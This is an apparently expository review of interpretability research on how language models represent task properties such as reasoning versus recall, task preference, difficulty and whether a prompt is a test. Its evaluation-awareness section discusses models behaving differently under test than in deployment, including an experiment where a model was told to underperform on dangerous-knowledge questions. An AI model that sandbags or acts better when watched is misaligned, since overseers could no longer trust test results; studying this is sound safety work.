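$$H_\ell=-\sum_x p_\ell(x)\log p_\ell(x)$$

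where $p_\ell(x)$ is the probability of token *x* at layer ℓ. The entropy is high if many tokens are about equally likely and low if one dominates. The values across all layers form an *entropy profile*, and the researchers joined the profiles for successive tokens of the answer.

In one experiment, six models received short stories with one of three tasks: continue the story, count its words, or identify its main idea or subject. Stories from the same collection appeared with every task, so their subject matter couldn't identify the task. Some stories had their words in random order, and the instruction came either before or after the story. A classifier that looks up the most similar known profiles distinguished the tasks with AUROCs from 0.95 to 0.98.

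But the three tasks also call for different kinds of answer. A word count is mostly a number, while a continuation can begin in many ways, so their entropies should differ even if the model doesn't represent task types. Ali and colleagues found that entropy profiles also distinguished poems, scientific pieces and chat logs, with AUROCs of 0.97 or higher. Each task's instruction also had only two wordings, so the classifier could have matched a new prompt to earlier ones with the same wording.

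### Grouping tasks by what the model learns from them

An earlier approach compares tasks by how training on one affects the others. In *Interpretability of Language Models via Task Spaces*, Weber, Bruni and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned small models on one point of English grammar at a time and measured how performance on the others changed. If training on one task improves performance on another, the model probably handles them in a related way.

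The difficulty is that any sentence gives practice in many points of grammar at once. To isolate one of them, the researchers used pairs such as "John did not see anything" and the ungrammatical "John did see anything". They calculated the gradient for each sentence and trained on the difference,

$$g^{\Delta}=g^{+}-g^{-}$$

so that most of what the two sentences share cancels out. They could also compare two tasks directly through the cosine between their gradient differences.

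Weber and colleagues applied this to 67 grammar tasks, which linguists had sorted into broader phenomena such as agreement and ellipsis. In their largest model, with 203 million parameters, gradient similarity correlated 0.44 with this sorting and 0.18 with vocabulary overlap. Tasks on agreement between determiners and nouns ("this book", "these books") helped one another, tasks on what a pronoun can refer to had almost no effect on one another, and tasks on irregular word forms interfered with one another. They caution that their training and test sentences came from the same templates, so the models may have learned quirks of the templates instead of the grammar.

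### Why the groupings differ

Each of these measurements picks up some differences between tasks and misses others. Average activation size leaves out direction, entropy leaves out which tokens are likely, and an analysis of connections is sensitive to the route that information takes. Learning effects test more directly whether two tasks share something, because they depend on whether a change that helps with one also helps with the other.

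The choice of tasks matters as much, because clusters reflect the largest differences in the data. Bracket matching differs from reading comprehension in far more ways than two algebra solutions differ from each other. Within one source of maths problems, the format and much of the vocabulary stay the same, so differences in method, length or layout can determine the clusters. The five broad groups in Hu and Ramachandran's study therefore don't conflict with the finer ones in Goudarzi and colleagues' study.

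K-means also puts every problem in exactly one group, so the grouping must follow either method or subject, even if the model represents both. A probe might still detect both, as in the earlier toy example, where clustering would find the domains but miss difficulty.

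## Which other properties of a task have been found as directions?

Clustering can miss the property a researcher cares about, so researchers also choose a property in advance and look for its direction. Besides difficulty, these properties include whether a task needs reasoning or recall, whether a model tends to choose the task over others, and whether the prompt is a test. Each tends to occur together with a more superficial feature, such as numbers, a subject or a layout.

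### Reasoning and recall

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for a direction that separates questions that require reasoning, such as working out (5 + 2) × 3, from questions that require only recall, such as naming the capital of the United States. They used base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2, Mistral and OLMo 2, each with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

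The reasoning questions came from GSM8K, from translations of its problems into ten languages (MGSM), and from part of MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark that covers 14 fields. The recall questions came from the rest of MMLU-Pro, from a set of factual questions called PopQA, and from the humanities section of C-Eval, a collection of Chinese exam questions. GPT-4o gave each MMLU-Pro question a reasoning score between 0 and 1, which determined its group.

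With *R* as the reasoning questions, *M* as the recall questions and $h_\ell(x)$ as the activation at the last token of prompt *x*, the direction and its use in steering are

$$r_\ell=\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x\in R}h_\ell(x)-\frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{x\in M}h_\ell(x),\qquad h'_\ell(x)=h_\ell(x)+\alpha\, r_\ell$$

A positive α pushes the model toward its average state for reasoning questions, and a negative α pushes it toward recall.

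In the middle layers, activations for reasoning questions mostly had a positive cosine similarity with the direction, while those for recall questions mostly had a negative one. The base and instruction-tuned versions gave very similar results in three of the four families, which suggests that the distinction forms during pretraining. A question's position along the direction rose with GPT-4o's score, with a Spearman correlation of 0.84 in the base Llama model and 0.75 in the base Mistral model. Programming problems fell near the middle, which Hong and colleagues take to mean that programming needs both abilities. It could also mean that the direction carries little information about code.

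The direction seems to be distinct from difficulty. The base Llama model did worse on the reasoning part of MMLU-Pro than on the recall part (24% against 41%), but better on GSM8K, which tests reasoning, than on PopQA, which tests recall (49% against 33%).

The direction between recall and reasoning may, however, be largely a direction for numbers. GPT-4o scored the questions under instructions to add 0.5 if a question contains numerical values and 0.3 for each calculation step, and to treat inference in the humanities as recall. One example in the instructions, a legal question about an injured neighbor's claim for damages, scores 0.35, which puts it on the recall side even though the accompanying comment describes it as needing several steps of reasoning. The other reasoning sets consist of arithmetic word problems, so nearly all the "reasoning" in the study involves numbers. The variety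 of languages and subjects doesn't rule out this explanation, since there are numbers in all of them. A fairer test would use legal arguments without numbers as the reasoning questions, and dates and populations as the recall questions. All six sets also contributed to the two averages, so the separation between them doesn't test whether the direction transfers to new sets.

For steering, Hong and colleagues chose α separately on validation questions and measured accuracy on test questions. The table gives the base models' gains in percentage points.

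| Model | MMLU-Pro (recall) | PopQA | C-Eval | MMLU-Pro (reasoning) | GSM8K | MGSM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 7.2 | 2.2 | 2.2 | 9.3 | 4.1 | 6.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 12.6 | 1.1 | 0 | 15.5 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| Mistral 7B | 5.8 | 0.8 | 5.8 | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 5.6 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 5.2 | 0.8 | 1.2 |

Most of the large gains are on MMLU-Pro, and the median gain on the other sets is only 1.2 points. Hong and colleagues report no comparison with random directions tuned in the same way, so we can't tell how much of the gain depends on this direction. The models also had to answer within 200 tokens, and steering could have helped some of them finish within that limit.

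A further experiment gives better evidence. Hong and colleagues varied α on GSM8K, the recall part of MMLU-Pro, and GSM-Symbolic, which contains 50 versions of each of 100 GSM8K problems, with different numbers. Positive values raised accuracy on both sets of maths problems. Negative values raised it on the recall questions and lowered it on GSM-Symbolic. If changing α had merely disturbed the model, it would probably have lowered accuracy on all three.

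Negative values hurt less on GSM8K than on GSM-Symbolic, and the smallest one helped slightly. The researchers suggest that the models had seen GSM8K in training and were partly remembering the answers. If so, the direction reflects both the type of question and how the model approaches it. But GSM-Symbolic may just be more sensitive to disturbance, and testing a random direction would have helped check this too.

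### Does the direction survive further training?

DiRL, a recent training method, computes the reasoning–recall direction once and keeps it fixed while reinforcement learning changes the model. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested whether the direction stays the same. Nabi compared a base version of the small model Qwen3-0.6B with a public version that another developer had trained with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that scores each attempt at a problem relative to other attempts at it. The comparison used 200 maths problems from GSM8K and MATH-500 and 200 trivia questions from PopQA and TriviaQA, with the two groups chosen to be similar in length.

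In both versions of the model, a single direction at the best layer separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.00, but the direction changed between versions. The cosine between the old and new directions averaged 0.45 over the 28 layers and fell to 0.17 in the middle of the network. Directions from probe weights gave almost the same figures. The model's activations for the same questions also changed a great deal, especially in the last layers. Nabi concludes that training preserved the information but changed how the model encodes it.

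The old direction may still work despite the cosine of 0.45. For example, if the recall questions stay at (0, 0) while training moves the reasoning questions from (1, 0) to (1, 2), the cosine between the old and new directions is 1/√5, or about 0.45. The old direction still separates the two groups perfectly because the first coordinate hasn't changed. Nabi tested each direction only in the model version it came from. Applying the old direction to the new activations would show whether a method like DiRL has a problem. Nabi also compared only two versions, so something other than the reinforcement learning may have caused part of the change.

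The perfect scores are weak evidence about reasoning in any case. Maths problems and trivia questions use different words, and a classifier that used only TF-IDF word weights reached an AUROC of 0.99. Nabi acknowledges this and describes the result as a separation of these particular groups. Nabi also argues that the distinction is close to one-dimensional, because one direction did as well as a probe with all 1,024 coordinates. But a linear probe also scores each input by its position along one direction, so the comparison can't show whether more dimensions are involved.

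### Which task the model would choose

When a language model has to pick one of two tasks, it often picks the same one each time. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, a 2026 research report, looks for the source of these choices in Gemma-3-27B. "Like" in the title refers to the model's choices and doesn't imply that it feels anything.

The researcher collected 10,000 tasks, including real user requests, competition maths and harmful requests. The model saw two tasks at a time and had to choose one and complete it. Each task appeared in about 15 comparisons, from which the researcher estimated a score μ for every task such that

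$$P(\text{A over B})=\Phi(\mu_A-\mu_B)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two tasks with equal scores each have a 50% chance, and a task that scores one point higher than another has an 84% chance. Repeating the whole procedure gave nearly the same scores, with a correlation of 0.94. Maths and fiction ranked high, and harmful requests ranked low.

A linear probe then predicted these scores from the model's activations while the model read a single task and had no choice to make. The probe used activations at the marker that opens the model's turn, at layer 31 of 62. On new tasks, its predictions had a Pearson correlation of 0.86 with the scores. The same method also worked on GPT-OSS-120B.

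A probe could produce this result just by detecting maths, because the model represents whether a task is a maths problem and usually chooses maths problems. The report calls such a feature *descriptive*. An *evaluative* representation would encode how much the model values the task, whatever its subject, and would help determine its choice.

One way to separate the two is to test the probe on topics left out of its training data. The researcher sorted the tasks into 12 topics, trained the probe on 11 and tested it on the twelfth. The correlation was still 0.82, compared with 0.63 for the base version of Gemma and 0.35 for a small model that only turns text into vectors. After a reader objected that this last model was too weak to be a fair baseline, the researcher tried a stronger one. It did almost as well as base Gemma, so a good description of the task is enough to predict much of the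 preference.

The instruction-tuned model still had an advantage, but the comparison wasn't quite equal because the researcher probed it at the turn marker and base Gemma at the last token of the task. Instruction tuning may have taught the model to collect information at that marker without giving it any new evaluations.

Changing the preference while keeping the task is a better test. The researcher added instructions such as "You hate cheese" or ones that expressed a passion for it, and measured how the model's choices and the probe's scores changed. For tasks on the topic in question, the two changes correlated at 0.95. A probe that only detected cheese would give the task the same score under either instruction. The correlation was still 0.88 when the instructions expressed opposite preferences for a task's topic and its type, such as loving cheese and finding maths tedious, or the reverse,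 for a maths problem about cheese.

In another experiment, the researcher wrote pairs of ten-sentence biographies for the model to adopt. The biographies in each pair differed in one sentence, which expressed either interest in a topic or dislike of it. The researcher compared the probe's scores for 50 tasks under the two versions. The task matching the topic came first in 36 of 40 comparisons and second in the other four.

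These instructions name the topic and state an attitude to it, so the probe could be picking up whether the surrounding text speaks well of the task's subject. Role-playing makes this harder, because a character's preferences are partly implicit. The probe had been trained on the model's default behavior, and the researcher tested it on four characters:

| Character | Correlation between the probe's scores and the character's choices |
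|---|---|
| Practical Midwesterner | 0.74 |
| Lover of beauty who detests maths | 0.73 |
| Villain | 0.38 |
| Sadist | −0.16 |

The sadist is the most informative of these because it liked harmful requests most, while the default model avoids them. A probe that measured only evaluation should have followed this reversal, but the original probe didn't. A probe trained on the villain predicted the sadist's choices with a correlation of 0.68. Training on several characters instead of one also improved the results, even with the same number of tasks. This suggests that the original direction mixes evaluation with features that usually accompany it, such as harmfulness, and that more varied training data can partly separate them.

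The researcher also tested whether the direction affects the model's choices. While the model read two tasks, the researcher added the direction at the first task's tokens and subtracted it at the second's. Across 300 pairs with no consistent winner, this changed the probability of choosing the first task by about 17 percentage points. Random directions had an average effect of less than one point. Some of these pairs may have had no consistent winner only because the model tended to pick whichever task came first, so the effect on evenly matched tasks is uncertain. A direction for maths or harmlessness would have been a stricter comparison than a random one.

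When the model instead rated single tasks, steering at the task's tokens had no noticeable effect, though steering at the turn marker raised the ratings in two of three answer formats. The direction has some influence, but the researcher describes the causal evidence as weak.

### Whether the prompt is a test

The same maths problem can come from a pupil who wants help or from a researcher who is testing the model. Safety researchers want to know whether models can distinguish tests from ordinary use (*deployment*), an ability they call *evaluation awareness*. This matters because test results would be misleading if a model behaved better in tests than in deployment.

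Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, built their main probe for Llama-3.3-70B from 203 questions that ask the model whether it is in an evaluation. They subtracted the model's average activation after one answer from its average after the other. They tested the resulting direction on the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), which contains prompts labeled as typical of testing or of deployment. The direction separated the two kinds of prompt with an AUROC of 0.82, compared with 0.58 for prompt length, 0.60 for the number of special characters and 0.52 for random directions. They chose the best of 80 layers using the same prompts, so the true AUROC is probably somewhat lower.

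Going from direct questions to ordinary prompts is a substantial change, and of the probes Nguyen and colleagues tried, this one also transferred best to benchmarks and collections of user requests. But benchmark prompts look different from user requests. Nguyen and colleagues noticed that the probe tended to classify structured text as a test and misclassified user requests that resembled benchmark maths. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025) used the same training questions and also measured its probes on SAD, so its results can't show whether such probes detect tests or layout.

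In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested this directly on Llama-3.1-8B by varying source and layout separately. The benchmark questions came from three standard tests, and the user requests came from a collection of ChatGPT conversations. Devbunova also had a language model rewrite user requests in the format of benchmark questions, and used opening lines from a dialogue test as evaluation prompts that look like conversation. The table shows how often each probe classified the prompts as an evaluation.

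| Probe's training data | Benchmark questions | Lines from a dialogue test | User requests | User requests rewritten as benchmark questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions and user requests | 98.8% | 0% | 0% | 94.5% |
| All four kinds | 98.5% | 100% | 0% | 7.2% |

The first probe's classifications depended on layout in every column. Devbunova also rewrote user requests in an academic tone without changing their structure, and the probe classified almost none of them as evaluations. So it was detecting features such as answer options, not formal language.

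The second probe looks much better, but Devbunova tested it on new prompts from the same four sources. It could have learned to recognize the style of the dialogue test and of the user requests, which is the same dataset confound. Devbunova also applied both probes to 920 prompts from AdvBench and HarmBench, two collections of harmful requests for testing models' safety. Both probes classified every prompt as deployment, even though the prompts come from evaluations. The second probe's failure on new sources supports the confound explanation.

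The labels are also debatable because they record where a prompt came from. A question with four lettered options usually comes from a test, so a model can reasonably classify a user request rewritten in that format as a test. The first line of a dialogue from a test may contain no sign of its source. A probe could therefore represent "this is probably a test" quite well and still do badly on these labels.

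Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, compared the answers of 37 open models with their activations. The best model reached an AUROC of 0.71 in judging whether a conversation came from an evaluation. On Devbunova's prompts, the best score was 0.62, so the models' answers also depended heavily on layout. Rewording SAD prompts lowered one Gemma model's accuracy from 58% to 34%, but probes trained on the original wording kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 on reworded versions of new prompts.

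Nayan and colleagues conclude that the models have an internal representation that doesn't depend on format. However, rewording a prompt doesn't change its subject, so a probe that had learned which subjects are common in tests would also work on the reworded prompts.

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) builds its probe from 16 pairs of prompts. The prompts in each pair are about the same task and match in style, length and topic, so a difference in task can't explain the direction. They differ only in wording that indicates evaluation or deployment. But the evaluation prompts can mention a benchmark or test explicitly, so the direction may partly track those words.

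The results of steering evaluation awareness depend on the method. Nguyen and colleagues instructed their model to underperform on questions about dangerous knowledge, which lowered its accuracy from 58.6% to 15.6%. Steering with the probe recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while a sentence stating that the model was in deployment recovered 83%. That sentence also included an assurance that the model needn't worry about being shut down, so it may have worked for reasons unrelated to evaluation awareness.

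Nayan and colleagues found little effect from steering at one layer, but steering a Llama model at three layers changed its behavior on three tasks. Random vectors did not have these effects. Steering toward "evaluation" made the model label every deployment prompt in SAD as an evaluation. It also made the model carry out harmful requests about 7.5 percentage points more often, and steering toward "deployment" reduced the rate by about the same amount.

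That last result is odd, because telling models that a grader would assess their answer had the opposite effect. Averaged over 35 models, it lowered compliance with harmful requests from 18% to 13%. The steering vector clearly affects behavior, but it doesn't seem to have the same effect as the belief it's supposed to represent.

### How the three compare

| Property | Readable | Transfer | Causal effect |
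|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning or recall | AUROC of 1.00 in Nabi's small model, but 0.99 from word weights alone | Hong and colleagues left no question set out when computing the direction | Accuracy rose in 22 of 24 cases, with no random directions for comparison |
| Task preference | Correlation of 0.86 with the model's choices | 0.82 on new topics, but −0.16 for a character with reversed preferences | About 17 points on borderline choices, against less than one for random directions |
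| Test or deployment | AUROC of 0.82 in Nguyen and colleagues' study | Survives rewording, but Devbunova's first probe failed when the layout changed | Little at one layer, clear effects at three layers, none from random vectors |

Task preference has the strongest evidence for a representation that goes beyond surface cues, mainly because the researcher could reverse the preference without changing the task's text. Its steering effect is modest, however. The reasoning–recall studies have high scores and cover a wide range of subjects, but they are weaker evidence because they never separate reasoning from numbers or vocabulary. Researchers have separated evaluation awareness from layout, but each attempt left another cue in place, such as the prompt's source or subject.

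## Why would abstract structure form without being trained for?

Language models are trained to predict text, which does not explicitly require them to represent difficulty or any other task property as a direction in their activations. There is still a theoretical reason to expect such directions. A network that makes many predictions from the same few underlying quantities can base them all on one encoding of those quantities, and under some conditions ordinary training produces that encoding.

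### Four questions about two hidden variables

Suppose a network reads maths problems from a forum and has to predict what follows each one. The problems vary in how many steps the solution takes, *s*, and in how rare the required knowledge is, *k*. The network never receives either number, so these are *hidden variables*. Both are zero for an average problem, and they determine the answers to four questions:

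| Question | The answer is yes if |
|---|---|
| Does the solution fill more than a page? | s > 0 |
| Does the solution cite a named theorem? | k > 0 |
| Do readers call the problem hard? | s + k > 0 |
| Do readers call the problem tedious? | s − k > 0 |

Each answer depends only on the sign of a weighted sum of *s* and *k*, so the network could answer all four questions from two coordinates that hold these values, instead of learning a separate detector for each question. It could use the same coordinates for a fifth question, such as whether 2s + k > 0, and would only have to learn new weights.

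This shows that one shared code is enough, but not that training will find it. Johnston and Fusi (2023), in *Abstract representations emerge naturally in neural networks trained to perform multiple tasks*, explain why it tends to. Let *x* be the list of *D* hidden variables and *A* a matrix with a row of weights for each of *P* questions. Let *r(x)* be the activations in the last layer before the answers, and *W* the weights that turn those activations into answers. In a simplified network, the error on one example is

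$$L(x)=\tfrac12\big\lVert \mathrm{sign}(Ax)-W\,r(x)\big\rVert^2$$

and each training step pushes *r(x)* in the direction

$$W^{\top}\big(\mathrm{sign}(Ax)-W\,r(x)\big)$$

The activations therefore come to resemble a linear transformation of the correct answers. The answers are correlated, which gives them a simple structure. For example, readers are more likely to call a problem hard if its solution fills more than a page. If *s* and *k* are independent and normally distributed, 85% of the variance in the four answers lies along two directions, one for *s* and one for *k*. In general, the answers take up roughly as many dimensions as there are questions or hidden variables, whichever is fewer. Once there are more questions than variables, further questions mostly strengthen the same few directions.

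Johnston and Fusi tested this with five hidden variables. They first scrambled the variables into a code in which only about 4% of the units were active for any input. A linear classifier fitted on half the range of inputs did much worse on the other half. They then trained networks to answer random yes-or-no questions about the hidden variables, and repeated the classifier test on the networks' activations, using new questions. With eight training questions, accuracy on the unseen half exceeded 90%. Networks trained on only one or two questions kept little information beyond the answers.

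### Recovering the variables from the answers

*Disentangling Representations through Multi-task Learning* (Vafidis, Bhargava and Rangel, 2024) proves that an ideal predictor must contain the shared code. Suppose a network receives *s* and *k* with random noise and gives correct probabilities for the answers. If it gives an 84% chance that the solution is longer than a page, its estimate of *s* must be one standard deviation of the noise above zero. If it gives a 16% chance that the solution uses a named theorem, its estimate of *k* must be one standard deviation below zero. The two estimates add up to zero, so the chance that readers call the problem hard must be 50%. The estimates can be calculated from the probabilities, so the network's activations must contain the estimates too.

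For any number of questions, the estimate of the hidden variables is

$$\hat{x}=(C^{\top}C)^{-1}C^{\top}\Big(\tfrac{\sigma}{\sqrt{t}}\,\Phi^{-1}(\hat{Y})+b\Big)$$

where *C* holds the questions' weights (each row scaled to length one), *b* their thresholds and $\hat Y$ the network's probabilities. The noise has standard deviation σ, *t* is the number of noisy observations, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. The formula works only if there are at least as many independent questions as hidden variables. It also needs noise, because without it every probability would be 0 or 1 and would no longer show how far a problem is from the threshold.

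Vafidis and colleagues confirmed this in small networks. Transformers with the GPT-2 architecture generalized almost perfectly to unseen parts of the range whenever there were at least as many questions as variables. A recurrent network, which processes its input one time step at a time, failed to form a proper map of the variables when trained without noise. The proof covers only the activations from which a network directly produces its answers, but many of the task directions found in language models come from middle layers.

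Related effects also appear for properties of whole tasks. When researchers trained recurrent networks on 20 laboratory tasks at once, many of the networks developed clusters of units that each served a process common to several tasks. One task was to respond toward a stimulus, and another was to respond away from it. Adding a delay, so that the network had to remember the stimulus, shifted the average activations for both tasks in much the same direction, which can be read as a shared direction for the property "needs memory". But some networks learned all 20 tasks without forming many clusters, and whether clusters formed depended mainly on the units' activation function. *Building compositional tasks with shared neural subspaces* (Tafazoli, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2025) found that monkeys switching between three related tasks also reused the same patterns of neural activity.

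### Does next-word prediction meet the conditions?

A language model gives a probability for every word in its vocabulary, so it in effect answers thousands of questions about each text. In *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024) analyze this case using a simplified model of text in which hidden concepts determine the words. They show that two things together promote linear representations of the concepts: next-word prediction and the kind of solution that gradient descent favors. They also confirmed some of the theory's predictions in LLaMA-2. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) starts from a table of which words follow which contexts in the training text. Concepts emerge as the table's main directions of variation, much as *s* and *k* do in the four answers above.

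For a property like difficulty, though, several of the assumptions are doubtful. One is that enough predictions depend on the property. Johnston and Fusi expect a variable that no task uses to remain in the activations, but not in an abstract form. Difficulty affects how long a solution is and whether someone asks for a hint, but it doesn't affect most of the words in a text.

The predictions must also depend on the variable in a fairly simple way. Johnston and Fusi made yes-or-no questions by dividing the range of the hidden variables into a grid and assigning an answer to each cell at random. Networks trained only on these grid questions did not form a strongly abstract code, because the answer to one question is little help in predicting the answer to another. Much of what a language model learns is similarly arbitrary, such as which city is the capital of Peru. However, the grid questions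 did little harm when mixed with simpler ones. Networks trained on 15 of the original questions kept a strongly abstract code even with 45 grid questions added.

Vafidis and colleagues argue that the different tasks should constrain the representation simultaneously, and that this explains why networks that perform one task at a time, depending on the context, typically don't develop separate directions for the variables. This condition may still hold for a language model, even though it learns from only one actual next word at each position. Johnston and Fusi also trained networks that received the answer to only one question per example, and these needed 11 questions instead of eight to reach 90%. They still had to produce an answer to every question each time, just as a language model has to give a probability to every word.

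The theory gives less reason to expect a code that is shared across domains. In another of Johnston and Fusi's experiments, each question applied to only half of the range, and the networks needed 14 questions. They could still learn a common code because the halves were chosen at random and overlapped. If some predictions depended only on the difficulty of maths and others only on the difficulty of code, a model could make all of them with two perpendicular directions. Predictions that depend on difficulty in either subject, such as whether the writer goes on to say "I've been stuck on this for days", would favor a shared direction. How much of the code for difficulty is shared should therefore depend on how many such predictions there are.

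Even with the right set of tasks, the geometry also depends on the network's initial connection strengths. The review *Continual task learning in natural and artificial agents* describes networks that judged whether to plant a tree by its leaf density in one garden and by its branch density in another. With some initial strengths, the networks learned to compress the feature that was irrelevant in each garden, while with others they learned the task but kept the layout of the input.

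### A rule that reverses without notice

These arguments concern small networks or simplified models of text. To look for abstract geometry in full-sized language models, Zeng and Wang gave people and models a game with four nonsense words, such as "baf", "teq", "zir" and "dru". The player sees one word at a time and answers "left" or "right". A correct answer earns $25 or $5, and a wrong one earns nothing. Two hidden contexts determine which answers are correct, for example:

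| Word | Correct answer in context 1 | Correct answer in context 2 |
|---|---|---|
| baf | Left | Right |
| teq | Left | Right |
| zir | Right | Left |
| dru | Right | Left |

The context changes every 15 to 32 trials without notice, and every correct answer reverses. Suppose a player who has learned context 1 answers "left" to "baf" just after a change and is wrong. If "teq" comes next, a player who learns each word separately will still answer "left", because "teq" hasn't appeared since the change, while a player who has worked out that the context changed will answer "right". A correct answer to a word that hasn't yet appeared in the new context is therefore evidence that the player inferred the context from a single error.

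Zeng and Wang kept only sessions in which the player had clearly learned the rules before each change. They classified a session as showing inference if the player's accuracy on the first new word after the initial error was significantly above chance. This criterion is strict, because with 15 such words a player needs at least 12 correct answers, and a session with 11 counts as showing no inference.

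People met the criterion most often, followed by four proprietary models (including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) and then by open models from the Llama and Qwen families. Before any further training, the open models showed inference in 16.2% of sessions. Across 11 open models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, this rate rose with size and correlated with the logarithm of the parameter count at 0.827. In sessions with inference, accuracy fell almost to zero when the context changed, then recovered on the next new word to over 90% in people and about 80% in open models.

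The comparison favors the people, because Zeng and Wang excluded 17 of the 58 human sessions for overall accuracy below 80%. Even with a perfect memory, a person who relearned each word separately would make about four errors in an average block of 23 or 24 trials and score only about 83%. The cutoff therefore removed most people who didn't infer the context. The open models only had to beat chance on the trials just before each change.

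The open models also had a slightly different task from people. Their prompts always recorded the correct answer to each past trial, even when the model chose wrong, whereas people who chose wrong saw only that they had earned nothing. The whole session also stayed in the prompt, so once a trial showed that "baf" now goes with "right", a model could find an earlier stretch with the same pairing and copy the answer for "teq" from there. Correct answers alone therefore don't show that the model has a variable for the context.

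### What differed in the activations

Zeng and Wang therefore measured how the open models encoded the context just before each word appeared and just before the answer. They used ordinary decoding accuracy, CCGP (accuracy on combinations of conditions left out of training) and the parallelism score (how well the context's directions align across conditions).

| Measure for the context | Before the word: no inference | Before the word: inference | Before the answer: no inference | Before the answer: inference |
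|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding accuracy | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.86 |
| CCGP | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.58 | 0.67 |
| Parallelism score | 0.60 | 0.70 | 0.47 | 0.55 |

Before the word appeared, the context was almost as readable in sessions without inference as in sessions with it. This isn't surprising, because the recent correct answers are in the prompt. So the models that failed to infer the context usually still had information about it, but they didn't apply it to the new words straight after a change.

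The CCGP of 0.67 just before the answer is far from perfect, but a second analysis more directly tested the kind of transfer the game requires. The researchers trained a classifier to detect the context from trials with two words and tested it on trials with the other two. Its accuracy was 0.75 in sessions without inference and 0.85 in sessions with inference. The word's identity was almost perfectly readable in both groups, so the difference doesn't come from a generally clearer representation of the input.

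The difference was largest in the top third of the layers, where CCGP across pairs of words rose from 0.81 to 0.92. In the lower and middle layers, the differences before the answer were weaker or inconsistent. The lower layers already represented words well, while the shared direction for the context developed in higher layers.

But Zeng and Wang sorted the sessions by outcome, and larger models produced more of the successful ones. Context was also easier to decode in larger models. The comparison between sessions is therefore partly a comparison between large and small models, and the significance test doesn't correct for this because it shuffled the labels across all sessions instead of within each model.

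Another of their analyses is less exposed to this problem. Within the sessions that showed inference, the geometry of the context was weaker on trials the model got wrong. But errors are especially common just after a change, when the prompt still points to the old context, so we would expect a weaker code for the new context on those trials.

### Training the task, and training the geometry

To go beyond correlations, Zeng and Wang trained the open models in two ways. One was ordinary next-token prediction on records of the game, with different nonsense words from those in the final test. They scored the models only on the answers and rewards, leaving out the first trial after each change. With this training, the share of sessions with inference rose from 16.2% to 76.1%, the context's parallelism score from 0.48 to 0.64, and its CCGP from 0.59 to 0.67.

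The models were not trained to form parallel directions, so the result supports the idea that learning to predict from a hidden variable can produce an abstract code for it. But they were trained on whole sessions of the same game and scored on the answers that require inference. Ordinary text gives much less concentrated practice with any one hidden variable. The experiment also doesn't show that the new geometry caused the better answers, because the training could have produced both separately.

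In the second kind of training, they dropped word prediction and trained the model only to make each variable's difference vectors parallel. They computed these vectors for context, answer and reward, each time holding the other two variables fixed. Inference then appeared in 43.2% of sessions, 2.7 times the original rate. Accuracy on the first new word after a change rose from 45% to 63%.

The effect depended on which layers they trained. Applying the constraint to the higher layers raised accuracy on that word by about 21 percentage points, and applying it to the middle layers raised accuracy by 17 points. The 5-point gain for the lower layers was not statistically significant. This pattern matches the depth at which the context's geometry had differed between sessions.

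This is better evidence that the geometry matters, because the models were never trained to predict the answers. But the researchers imposed the parallel directions, so the result shows only that such a code can help a model, and doesn't show that one forms without being trained for. They also used the true context of every trial to decide which activations to compare. The training therefore gave the models both information about the hidden variable and a more orderly way to encode it, and either could have improved their answers. A stricter test would use the same context labels to train another copy of each model so that the context is readable but its directions aren't made parallel.

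## What would it mean for a model to have a general notion of difficulty?

The theoretical arguments treat difficulty as a hidden variable with one value for each problem. A real problem may not have a single value, because "difficult" has at least four meanings. It can mean that people often fail the problem, that a particular model often fails it, that the solution takes many steps, or that the model spreads its probability over several answers.

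Adding up a long list of numbers separates these meanings. People find sums demanding, and a long list takes many steps. Yet the 23 language models in *Artificial Effort* (2026) had an average accuracy of 100% on addition, and a model that always reaches the same right answer isn't uncertain. So the task is difficult in two senses and easy in the other two. Models were weaker at counting zeros, a visual search task that people find less demanding. Other problems separate the meanings in different ways:

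| Problem | People often fail | Model often fails | Many steps | Model uncertain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add up a long list of numbers | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Name the capital of Burkina Faso | Yes | No | No | No |
| Call a coin toss | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Answer a question that the model always gets wrong in the same way | Perhaps | Yes | Perhaps | No |

In most collections of problems, though, the meanings of difficulty overlap. *The Shared Word* (2026) sorted 200 Dutch word puzzles by how many of three human judgments were correct. The model Aya Expanse 32B solved 18% of the puzzles where all three judgments were wrong and 47% of those where all three were correct. But GPT-5.6 Sol solved 72.5% of the 43 puzzles where all three were wrong. A probe fitted to one kind of difficulty can therefore predict another kind fairly well in one model and badly in a stronger one.

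### Difficulty as a number

*Item response theory*, which psychologists developed for educational tests, separates the difficulty of a question from the ability of the person answering it. It gives each test-taker *i* an ability $\theta_i$ and each question *j* a difficulty $b_j$. The chance of a correct answer is

$$P(\text{correct})=\sigma(\theta_i-b_j),\qquad \sigma(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where σ is the logistic function. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance. The chance is 73% if ability is one unit higher and 88% if it is two units higher. Statisticians look for the abilities and difficulties that best explain a table of right and wrong answers. This lets them compare questions that different groups have answered, because a question that only strong students attempted doesn't count as easy just because most of them got it right. The human difficulty ratings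 for the AMC problems that Lugoloobi and colleagues used come from an analysis of this kind.

This simplest version, the Rasch model, implies that if one question is easier than another for one test-taker, it is easier for all of them. More flexible versions multiply the difference between ability and difficulty by a number specific to the question, so which of two questions is easier can depend on the test-taker's ability.

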